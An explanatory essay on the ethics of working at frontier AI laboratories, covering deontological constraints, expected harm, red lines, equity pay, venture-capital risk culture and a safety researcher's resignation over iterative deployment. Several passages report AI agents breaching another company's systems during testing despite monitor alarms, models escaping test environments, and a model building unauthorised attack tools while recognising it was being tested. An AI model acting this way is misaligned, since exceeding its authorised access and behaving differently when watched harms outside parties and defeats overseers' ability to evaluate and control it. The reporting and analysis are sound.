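# Ambition, moral red lines and the decision to join or leave a frontier AI laboratory

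## What are the two ways of thinking, and what decision do they bear on?

Frontier AI laboratories, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their senior researchers think the technology could end in disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. People who could work at these companies therefore disagree about whether they should, and much of the disagreement is between two ways of thinking. Some people admire those who attempt large things and accept that they may fail, while others believe there are things a person may not do, whatever doing them might achieve.

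Suppose a laboratory offers the same job to two engineers, Ruth and Owen, who have the same training and about the same talent. The job is to make models better at biology. It comes with a salary and a large grant of shares, which the company gives them in instalments over four years.

Ruth thinks about what she could achieve. On the web page for its sale of shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI, if people manage it well, could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach. If even a fraction of that is right, she will struggle to name a better use of her next ten years. Even if the project comes to nothing, she would rather have tried.

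Owen thinks about what he would be taking part in. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nobody has asked the people who would bear those risks whether they accept them. Owen can accept everything Ruth believes about cures, and that his own part would be tiny, and still think it would be wrong for him to help.

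### Constraints, common sense and expected harm

Ruth's outlook is the ethic of ambition, the view that it is admirable to attempt something large and uncertain, and acceptable to fail. It is more an ideal of how to live than a theory of right and wrong. It leaves open who bears the losses when the attempt fails.

Owen's outlook rests on a moral constraint, a rule against doing a certain kind of thing to others even when doing it would produce more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Consequentialism, the family of theories that judge choices by the states of affairs they bring about, seems to require killing the healthy patient, because four more people would be alive as a result, so long as nothing else of importance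 follows. Nearly everyone recoils at this, and deontology, the rival family of theories, in its familiar forms explains the reaction by a prohibition that good results cannot override.

On these accounts, a person may not do the forbidden thing even to stop others from doing more of it. If building dangerous AI were wrong in this way, Owen could not excuse his part by showing that it kept two more reckless companies from building theirs. Critics call this a paradox because, in such cases, following the rule results in more of the wrong it forbids.

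Deontologists also disagree about how firm constraints are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the Catholic tradition, in which one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with the view that a constraint may be broken when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls the second kind a threshold constraint, and the general position is called threshold deontology. This position is awkward to apply to AI, because Owen fears helping to cause a catastrophe while some of the people he would work with think they are preventing one.

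Common-sense morality means the everyday moral rules most people accept. McNaughton and Rawling find three elements in it: constraints, special obligations such as those of parents to their children, and permissions. Permissions matter for Ruth because most people think she may pursue a project she cares about without proving that it is how she could do the most good. Ordinary morality therefore allows ambition as well as refusal.

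Ordinary morality also treats harming as worse than failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts holding a baby's head under water with walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle. Both are dreadful, but only the first is a killing. Some philosophers, including James Rachels and Shelly Kagan, deny that the difference matters morally. Even those who accept the distinction have trouble applying it to an engineer who is one of several thousand people improving a model that somebody else might misuse.

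Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If a plan carries a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a separate 10% chance of killing 20, its expected harm is 10 plus 2, or 12 deaths. If the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, the expected harm is 800 million deaths. An engineer whose work lowered that chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, to 9.999%, would reduce the expected harm by 80,000 deaths, far more than the number of lives a doctor could hope to save in a career. If the work instead raised the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would increase the expected harm by 80,000 deaths.

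Nobody can measure a change that small, or be confident which way it goes. The 10% is itself a judgement rather than an observed frequency, though not an unusual one. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. So a person who counts expected harm could side with Ruth or with Owen, depending on whether they think the change raises or lowers the risk, which the evidence does not settle.

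### Unselfish ambition and self-regarding refusal

Casting Ruth as greedy and Owen as good doesn't fit the facts very well. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about the danger of AI, went to work at Anthropic. The company's seven cofounders have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, which could come to more than $100 billion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Each cofounder's equity is worth about $19.9 billion, so the pledge would still leave each with roughly $4 billion, and they might not fulfil it. But people who cared only about money would have no obvious reason to make such a pledge.

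Sincerely altruistic ambition may still leave a few people deciding a great deal for everyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that those who lead the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the cofounders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

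Refusal can also be about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one branch of deontology as the view that each of us should keep our own moral house in order, and reports that many readers find a "narcissistic flavor" in it. If Owen refuses the job, he avoids doing wrong himself, but the laboratory hires the next applicant and the people he was worried about are no safer.

A defender of Owen can answer that the constraint protects the people at risk and has little to do with his purity. Some deontologists do ground constraints in the rights of the person affected, above all a right not to be used, without consent, as a means to other people's benefit. That right explains the surgeon case well, since the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, but it explains Owen's case badly. The victims of an AI disaster would not be used as a means to the cures, which would arrive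 just as well if they lived. Owen needs a different right, something like a right not to have strangers gamble with your life. How much risk such a right forbids is a hard question, since every driver imposes a little on everyone else.

### Three kinds of red line

A red line is an act or condition that a person or company commits in advance to refuse, whatever the expected gain. People can make this commitment for many reasons, including a suspicion that they will judge badly once money and colleagues can influence them. A red line differs from a constraint, which is a claim about what is wrong and is true or false whether or not anyone accepts it. In arguments about AI laboratories, red lines concern uses, risk or conduct.

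A red line on uses rules out particular applications of a model, typically weapons or surveillance. Anthropic held to one in 2026, when it refused the Trump administration's demand to remove guardrails from its technology and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO*. Someone whose only red lines concern uses can build the most powerful model in the world with a clear conscience, as long as it is kept from customers who would use it in those ways.

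A line on risk rules out building past a given level of danger, whoever the customer is. The best-known company version is the responsible scaling policy, which requires a company to have certain safeguards ready before each step up in a model's abilities. Anthropic wrote one in 2023, and it seems to have prompted similar documents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some individuals hold stricter versions, such as the view that it is never acceptable to do work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours considers a similar view a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions.

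A red line based on risk is hard to apply because someone has to judge when the danger has arrived. Unlike a weapons contract, which has a date and a signature, a level of danger is an estimate, and the people who make it usually want to carry on. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Whether that crossed someone's red line depends on how they had worded the line beforehand.

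Lines on conduct concern a company's honesty and its treatment of people, for example whether it lies to the public or silences staff. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. A person could object to this practice while thinking OpenAI's models perfectly safe. Silencing former staff also makes it harder to learn whether a company has crossed other lines, because an applicant who wants to know whether it has kept its promises about risk would naturally ask the people who left.

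People can hold one of these objections without the other. An engineer who refuses all surveillance work may find talk of extinction silly, and another who fears extinction may not object to the army.

They also differ in who holds them. Management writes a company policy for thousands of people and can rewrite it, while a personal line covers one person, who alone decides when the company has crossed it and then lives with the consequences of acting. An employee may not notice which one they are relying on until the policy changes. Staff have little formal power to stop such a change. Anthropic, for example, created a special class of stock for its employees, but it carries a vote only on certain limited matters. Employees can otherwise try persuasion or resign. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories tried persuasion, in a letter calling for tools to deliberately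 slow automated AI development.

### The laboratories, the jobs and the pay

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety. The three companies compete hard, but Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. As of September, OpenAI was preparing its own listing, but the date had slipped towards 2027.

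Jobs at a laboratory fall into a few broad kinds. Capabilities staff make the models more powerful, through larger training runs or better algorithms. Safety staff study how to keep models under control and how to see what goes on inside them. Policy staff write the rules for releasing models and deal with governments. Security staff guard the trained models against theft. Many others work in sales, recruitment, communications and operations.

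80,000 Hours puts that last group with capabilities because it thinks the group's main effect is to help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI sooner. The guide advises readers to favour jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk and to avoid the rest unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. The nonprofit discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

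The categories overlap, since research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of safety research. It made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. People also move between categories. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles.

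Pay is very high, and much of it comes as shares. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people that year at a cost of about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. At Anthropic's offer price, its outstanding share awards were worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

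That average may hide large differences between employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) points out that the prospectus gives only totals, not individual holdings. Fore reports that at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more, so a recent recruit may have far less than $44 million. The total also combines stock options and restricted stock units. Options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91 at Anthropic, compared with the $83 that the public paid. Restricted stock units are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough.

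Equity vests once an employee has stayed until a set date, and an employee who leaves earlier loses whatever is unvested. The restricted stock units, which make up about $85 billion of the $232 billion total, were all unvested on the day of the listing. Limits on selling are separate and only delay the money. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and a further 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

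Many long-serving employees already have their fortunes. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, through sales the companies arranged while their shares were still private. These employees may barely notice the money they lose by resigning on principle. A newcomer is more likely to notice. If Owen overcame his doubts and took a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years, and the company crossed his red line after eighteen months, he could leave with $1.5 million but would give up $2.5 million. 80,000 Hours observes that some people in this position stay longer than they think they should, and advises keeping savings and friends outside the company from the start.

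## Why does Silicon Valley reward risk-taking, and where does that reasoning stop working?

The laboratories pay in shares because Silicon Valley start-ups do. A young company can rarely match the salaries at an established one, so it offers its staff shares. Most of these shares end up worthless, but the custom survives because a few make people rich. Venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, survives for the same reason, and the arithmetic of a single fund helps explain the ethic of ambition.

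### The arithmetic of a venture fund

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups. Sixty-five fail and return nothing. Thirty-one survive until a bigger company buys them, and return $1.5 million each, or $46.5 million in all. The other four return $50 million each, or $200 million in all. The fund has turned $100 million into $246.5 million, and if that took ten years, it earned about 9.4% a year before the managers' fees. Without those four companies, it would have lost more than half its money.

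An investor in this position loses $1 million by backing a failure but forgoes a profit of $49 million by turning down one of the four winners. A company is worth backing if its chance of returning $50 million is better than 1 in 50, even if it would otherwise be worthless. Investors who wait for proof that an idea works will miss most of the winners, so successful investors learn to like plans that sound slightly mad and to forgive founders who fail.

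Real returns are also lopsided. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, studied more than 21,000 American venture financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the investors had put in, about 4% returned at least ten times the money, and only 0.4% returned fifty times or more. The imaginary fund therefore has ten times the real share of fifty-fold winners. It also slightly overstates the losses, because many real failures return part of the money.

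William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found much the same in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), among start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% closed at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced roughly half of all returns. Venture capital is still not a reliable way to get rich. In *Private Equity Performance* (2014), Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found that the average American venture fund beat the stock market in the 1990s but trailed it in the 2000s.

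The fund also has an advantage over any employee because it owns a piece of all 100 companies. An engineer who spent a whole working life at ten of them, four years at each, would have about a 65% chance of missing all four winners. People will keep joining start-ups at those odds only if they can recover from failure.

### Why people can afford to fail

Part of the protection is legal. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company with $5 million causes $50 million of damage, its shareholders lose their $5 million, and its victims and creditors absorb the other $45 million. The rule is mostly sensible, since few people would buy shares in a company they don't run if its debts could cost them their house, but it doesn't reduce the damage.

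Silicon Valley's labour market also encourages risk-taking. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compared the region with Route 128, the belt of electronics companies around Boston. Both boomed in the 1970s and stumbled in the 1980s, but only Silicon Valley recovered quickly. Boston's big companies, such as the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, did most things in-house, kept their secrets and expected employees to stay. Silicon Valley engineers changed jobs often, swapped technical news with friends at rival companies, and felt more loyal to the technology than to their employers. A founder whose company had folded could raise money again or go back to a job without much shame.

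Ronald Gilson, a legal scholar, argued in 1999 that the law explained more of the difference. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, whereas Massachusetts enforced them at the time. Whichever explanation is right, an engineer in California who joined a start-up that failed lost some savings and a few years. The same freedom to change employers later let seven people leave OpenAI and start a direct competitor.

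Silicon Valley grew out of a walkout in 1957, when eight engineers left the transistor pioneer William Shockley to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them later founded Intel, and another, Eugene Kleiner, helped start a venture firm that backed Genentech. Genentech's scientists and their collaborators got bacteria to make human insulin. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev calculated in 2015 that venture-backed companies accounted for a fifth of the value of America's public companies and 44% of their research and development spending.

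The best moral argument for Silicon Valley's culture of risk may be that most of the benefit goes to people who never invested. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create, with most of the rest going to consumers through better and cheaper products.

Outsiders also bear some of the losses. Theranos, a celebrated Silicon Valley start-up, sold blood tests that gave some patients false results. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients.

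### From business sense to moral creed

The calculations so far show that risk-taking is profitable for a diversified investor with limited liability. They don't show that it is virtuous, but people in Silicon Valley have often turned the business case into a view about how everyone ought to behave.

Facebook's old motto was "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg told prospective investors in 2012 that people who never break anything are probably not moving fast enough. This is reasonable advice for programmers, because an engineer can usually repair a broken web page within an hour. By 2014, when Facebook replaced the motto with one about stable infrastructure, it had more than a billion users and its mistakes could do more harm. In 2018 the company admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence in Myanmar, a harm that engineers could not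 undo by fixing the software.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, who cofounded the browser company Netscape and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed risk management, technology ethics and the precautionary principle as enemies. The precautionary principle is the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

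This removes the distinction that common-sense morality draws between harming people and failing to help them. If a regulator who delays a cure is a murderer, then so is a company that rushes out a system that kills people. We can then only weigh one set of deaths against the other, which depends on how likely a disaster is. Andreessen had addressed that risk in an essay a few months earlier. He argued that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill humanity, because it is not a living thing with motives.

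So he and the people he attacks disagree about a fact at least as much as about a value. Later events have weakened his reason. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. These incidents are far from extinction, but they show that a model can behave unsafely without being alive or having human motives such as hatred.

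### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the logic of the venture fund to its limit. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would take a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep taking it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats about how anyone could know the odds were real.

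If the value of the world is 1, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, even though each round also multiplies the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Value if the world survives | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
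| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After 20 rounds the expected value is up by 49%, but the chance that anything is left is about 1.4 in a million. All of the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which there are more than a million worlds. Cowen suggested to Bankman-Fried that continuing to bet would lead to non-existence, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. That is true, but people find it alarming that the view accepts near-certain extinction for such a small chance.

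FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse does little to refute the theory of expected value, because many people commit fraud without any such theory and many who accept it pay their debts. The table shows the problem with the bet, which is the same whoever takes it.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of a bankroll to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. At even money with a 51% chance of winning, the answer is 2% each time. Someone who does this and loses 20 rounds in a row still has two thirds of their money, but their expected gain after 20 rounds is only 0.8%, compared with 49% for staking everything each time. A venture fund that puts 1% of its money into each company is roughly following Kelly's method. Bankman-Fried's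 bet stakes everything each time, and Kelly's method can't be applied when the bet is on whether the world survives, because the whole world is always at stake.

### Testing AI development against the conditions

Frequent failure does venture investors little harm because three conditions hold, though investors rarely need to think about them. Their losses are limited. Those losses fall mostly on people who agreed to the risk, chiefly investors and founders. Money, talent and a working economy remain for another attempt. Most of what AI laboratories do meets these conditions about as well as other software does. For example, when a chatbot invents a court case, somebody is embarrassed and the company trains it to do better.

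Limited liability caps what an AI laboratory's shareholders can lose, but not what everyone else can lose in the worst outcomes. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, a "very risky gamble". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that even the chief executives in that race concede it could end in human extinction. Someone who thinks, as Andreessen does, that this is a fantasy can reasonably apply the venture fund's reasoning to AI, because on that view the losses are still capped.

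A fund's investors choose their risk, and so do a laboratory's investors and staff, but people outside the laboratory have not agreed to theirs. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. One reply is that outsiders also get most of the benefits, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, and that societies adopted electricity without a vote. How much consent morality requires is a separate question, but defenders of AI development cannot justify the risk to outsiders by pointing to investors' consent, and need some other argument.

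Being able to try again matters most, because small risks add up when a company keeps taking them. If each new generation of models carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be about 82%. Those figures are invented, and the real risk per generation could be far lower, or could fall as researchers learn. OpenAI and its critics have been arguing about whether researchers learn fast enough.

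### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting the problems that appear in use. OpenAI used a form of it in 2019, releasing its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest version, partly to see whether people would misuse it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the fullest early defence of iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that theories about new technology tend to go wrong in practice, so a company has to learn by releasing less powerful versions. He also argued that gradual release gives the public and governments time to understand what is coming and respond. His argument implies that iterative deployment preserves the chance to try again, which a laboratory loses if it builds in secret and then reveals something very powerful.

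He also wrote that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. In 2025 the company sounded surer of its approach. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the caution over GPT-2 as suited to a world where artificial general intelligence arrives in one sudden leap. OpenAI now expected steady progress, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

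This argument is good if failures are small enough to survive, visible enough to notice, and similar enough to later failures to teach something, and if the company has time between releases to act on what it has learned. These conditions more or less held for ChatGPT in 2023, but in October 2026 a member of OpenAI's safety staff resigned because he thought they no longer did.

### David Robinson's resignation

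David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which by his account made him one of its longest-serving employees. On 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. On 3 October *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

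Robinson accepts that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, but he objects that the method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Mistakes that were tolerable with a weak model can therefore become intolerable with a strong one, even if the company is no more careless than before. He wrote that his former colleagues are smart and hard-working and try to make good choices, but that the company sprints from one launch to the next and does not take as much care as he thinks it needs to.

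According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather excitable Chinese account of the essay, he traces the problem to Silicon Valley's general confidence that someone will be able to fix whatever goes wrong. He also cites Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation the month before. Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carries a real risk, in the very near future, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which would leave no chance to fix the mistake and try again.

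Robinson's main evidence is two security failures that summer. In the first, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI tightened its security, but the defences failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and 新智元 reports that someone shut the training run down by hand two and a half hours later.

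This is a harder case for iterative deployment than a faulty product would be. The agents went astray during testing, before there was a release to learn from, and the first people to suffer from the mistake were at a different company. But nobody died, and OpenAI found out and changed its procedures, so a defender of trial and error could call this a useful warning. The second failure makes that harder to argue, because the company had just been warned.

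Robinson also doubts that tests can tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it has detected the test. 新智元 cites some later results in support. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on cybersecurity tasks, the model built and tried out attack tools without authorisation in almost 39% of runs, often while noting in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Apollo, an outside evaluator, concluded that good behaviour from a model this aware of tests could not show whether it was aligned, meaning whether it would act as people intend. Misbehaviour is also ambiguous when a model treats its environment as simulated. Either way, each trial gives the company less of the information that trial and error depends on.

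Robinson wants laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person pressing the wrong button cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in all his time at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He wants the companies to learn from people who have that experience. Before they build significantly stronger models, he also wants them to work out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching. He thinks staff are too rushed to consider large changes, so the pressure for them will have to come from outside.

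The comparison has weaknesses. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know by trial and error, from crashes and accidents. They could learn this way because even a terrible crash leaves the rest of aviation intact. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does research at OpenAI, responded to the essay that aviation learned its lessons painfully but slowly, and that AI does not have that much time. His point suggests that aviation's methods will be harder to copy, but it gives little reason to think trial and error is safer.

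Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so a model's second layer of protection may fail for the same unknown reason as the first. Caution can also lead to deaths. Strict rules helped make American reactors so expensive that utilities largely stopped ordering them and kept burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity. A laboratory run like a nuclear plant might delay a cure by years. Robinson's case depends on the possible disaster being much worse than that delay, as he believes it is.

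OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, using outside testers more and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The reply has some merit. That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because it had failed the company's safety tests, which is a lot to give up if safety is only for show. But much of the reply lists guardrails OpenAI was improving in response to problems, which is the approach Robinson had complained about.

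Former colleagues split over the essay. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, called Robinson sober and free of ideology, and agreed that safety practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, said that iterative deployment had perhaps made sense in the days of GPT-3, the 2020 model that came before ChatGPT, but not now. The pseudonymous commentator roon told Brundage that he had nothing to regret, because iterative deployment had been a huge success. They could both be right, since Brundage was talking mostly about the present and roon about the past.

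Other readers questioned Robinson's motives. Some wanted a rule that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience must disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson did disclose that he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention. Asking about the money is fair, but the answer does not affect whether a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm.

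## Does ordinary morality permit a small chance of an enormous harm?

Common-sense morality forbids endangering other people without a good reason. A hunter who fires into bushes where children may be playing does wrong even if he hits nobody. But most people make exceptions. A surgeon may expose a consenting patient to serious risk. People are also more lenient when whoever creates a danger can pay for the damage, which is one reason the law requires drivers to carry insurance. And they tolerate small dangers that everyone imposes on everyone else. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a ten-mile trip to the airport has roughly a one in eight million chance of killing somebody. Pedestrians accept this partly because most of them also travel by car.

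An AI system with a 10% chance of killing everyone fits none of these exceptions. The people at risk have not agreed to it. Nobody would be left after a disaster to pay or receive compensation. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable danger on the staff of a laboratory in San Francisco.

Someone who counts expected harm reaches the same verdict, since a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive is 820 million expected deaths, around ten times the toll of the Second World War. Building the system could still be right if its benefits were extraordinary or if the alternative were worse, for example if a more careless company would otherwise build it with a 20% risk.

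Minimising expected deaths can conflict with treating people fairly. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger.

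He also points out that expected values are most reliable when chance evens out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people a year will be alive who would otherwise have died. Extinction can't average out like this, because the system kills either everyone or no one. The expected figure of 820 million deaths is useful for comparing options, but it isn't a forecast, since no possible outcome has that death toll.

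### When a prohibition meets a probability

A constraint against killing gives a clear answer in the case of the surgeon, because the healthy patient would certainly die, but not in the case of a driver, who only might kill someone. In 1974 Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending very strong individual rights, asked how small a chance of killing someone would still violate a right not to be killed. He considered banning risky acts, and also allowing them as long as people compensate their victims. According to an account from Stockholm University, neither answer is entirely satisfactory, and rights against every risk would lead to paralysis, since most things people do could hurt somebody.

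Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply an absolute constraint, one that holds whatever the consequences, to risky acts. If the constraint forbids any chance of the wrong, nobody may drive, and no court may jail anyone, since some convicts are innocent. If it applies only when the wrong is certain, it will hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain. If it applies above a limit somewhere in between, such as 5%, someone could take a 4% risk of killing a person for a good enough reason, but could never take a 6% risk.

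Any probability threshold for when imposing a risk becomes wrong looks arbitrary. Nozick observed that the rights tradition counts stealing even a pin as a violation, and since it doesn't ignore small harms, it has no obvious grounds for ignoring small probabilities. A low probability isn't always an excuse either. Suppose one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers holds a single bullet and the rest are empty. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, about a hundredth of the chance that a typical American driver causes one in a year of driving, yet few people would say he did nothing wrong.

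Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a further problem with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. We have added some numbers. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may shoot a skier who is doing it on purpose, but must never shoot one who is oblivious. He thinks each has a 4% chance of being oblivious. If the limit on the risk of wrongly killing someone is 5%, he may shoot either skier. But if he shoots both, the chance that he wrongly kills at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so he apparently may not shoot both. If he could hit them both with one bullet, that single act would certainly break the limit, though it is hard to believe that the number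 of bullets matters.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, suggests that absolutists should always judge each choice separately. He admits that this has an odd consequence. If a marksman can only shoot two skiers together or shoot neither, he must let twenty people die, even though he would be allowed to shoot both if he could decide about each one separately.

Tarsney also argues against absolutism in small steps. It seems acceptable to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it for a different group of ten, even though there is then a 99.996% chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person. It is hard to see why one person should not be allowed to take the same thousand risks, or to take them all by pressing one button. That person will kill about ten innocent people to save 10,000, which is the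 kind of trade absolutists wanted to rule out.

A laboratory that holds each new model to a fixed risk limit has the same problem as the marksman. Two models with a 4% risk each would pass, though together they would expose the world to a 7.84% risk. Counting past risks towards the limit creates other problems, which Huemer illustrates with juries. A juror who had already helped convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in the next trial than a fellow juror who had not. And if a company has to count its rivals' risks as well as its own, a careful newcomer might not be allowed to do anything.

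### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied to Jackson and Smith that a limit can work if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% chance of wrongful death, and that chance does not change when the marksman also shoots somebody else. This would also explain why a country may have criminal courts. Some innocent person will certainly go to prison, but the risk to any particular citizen stays small.

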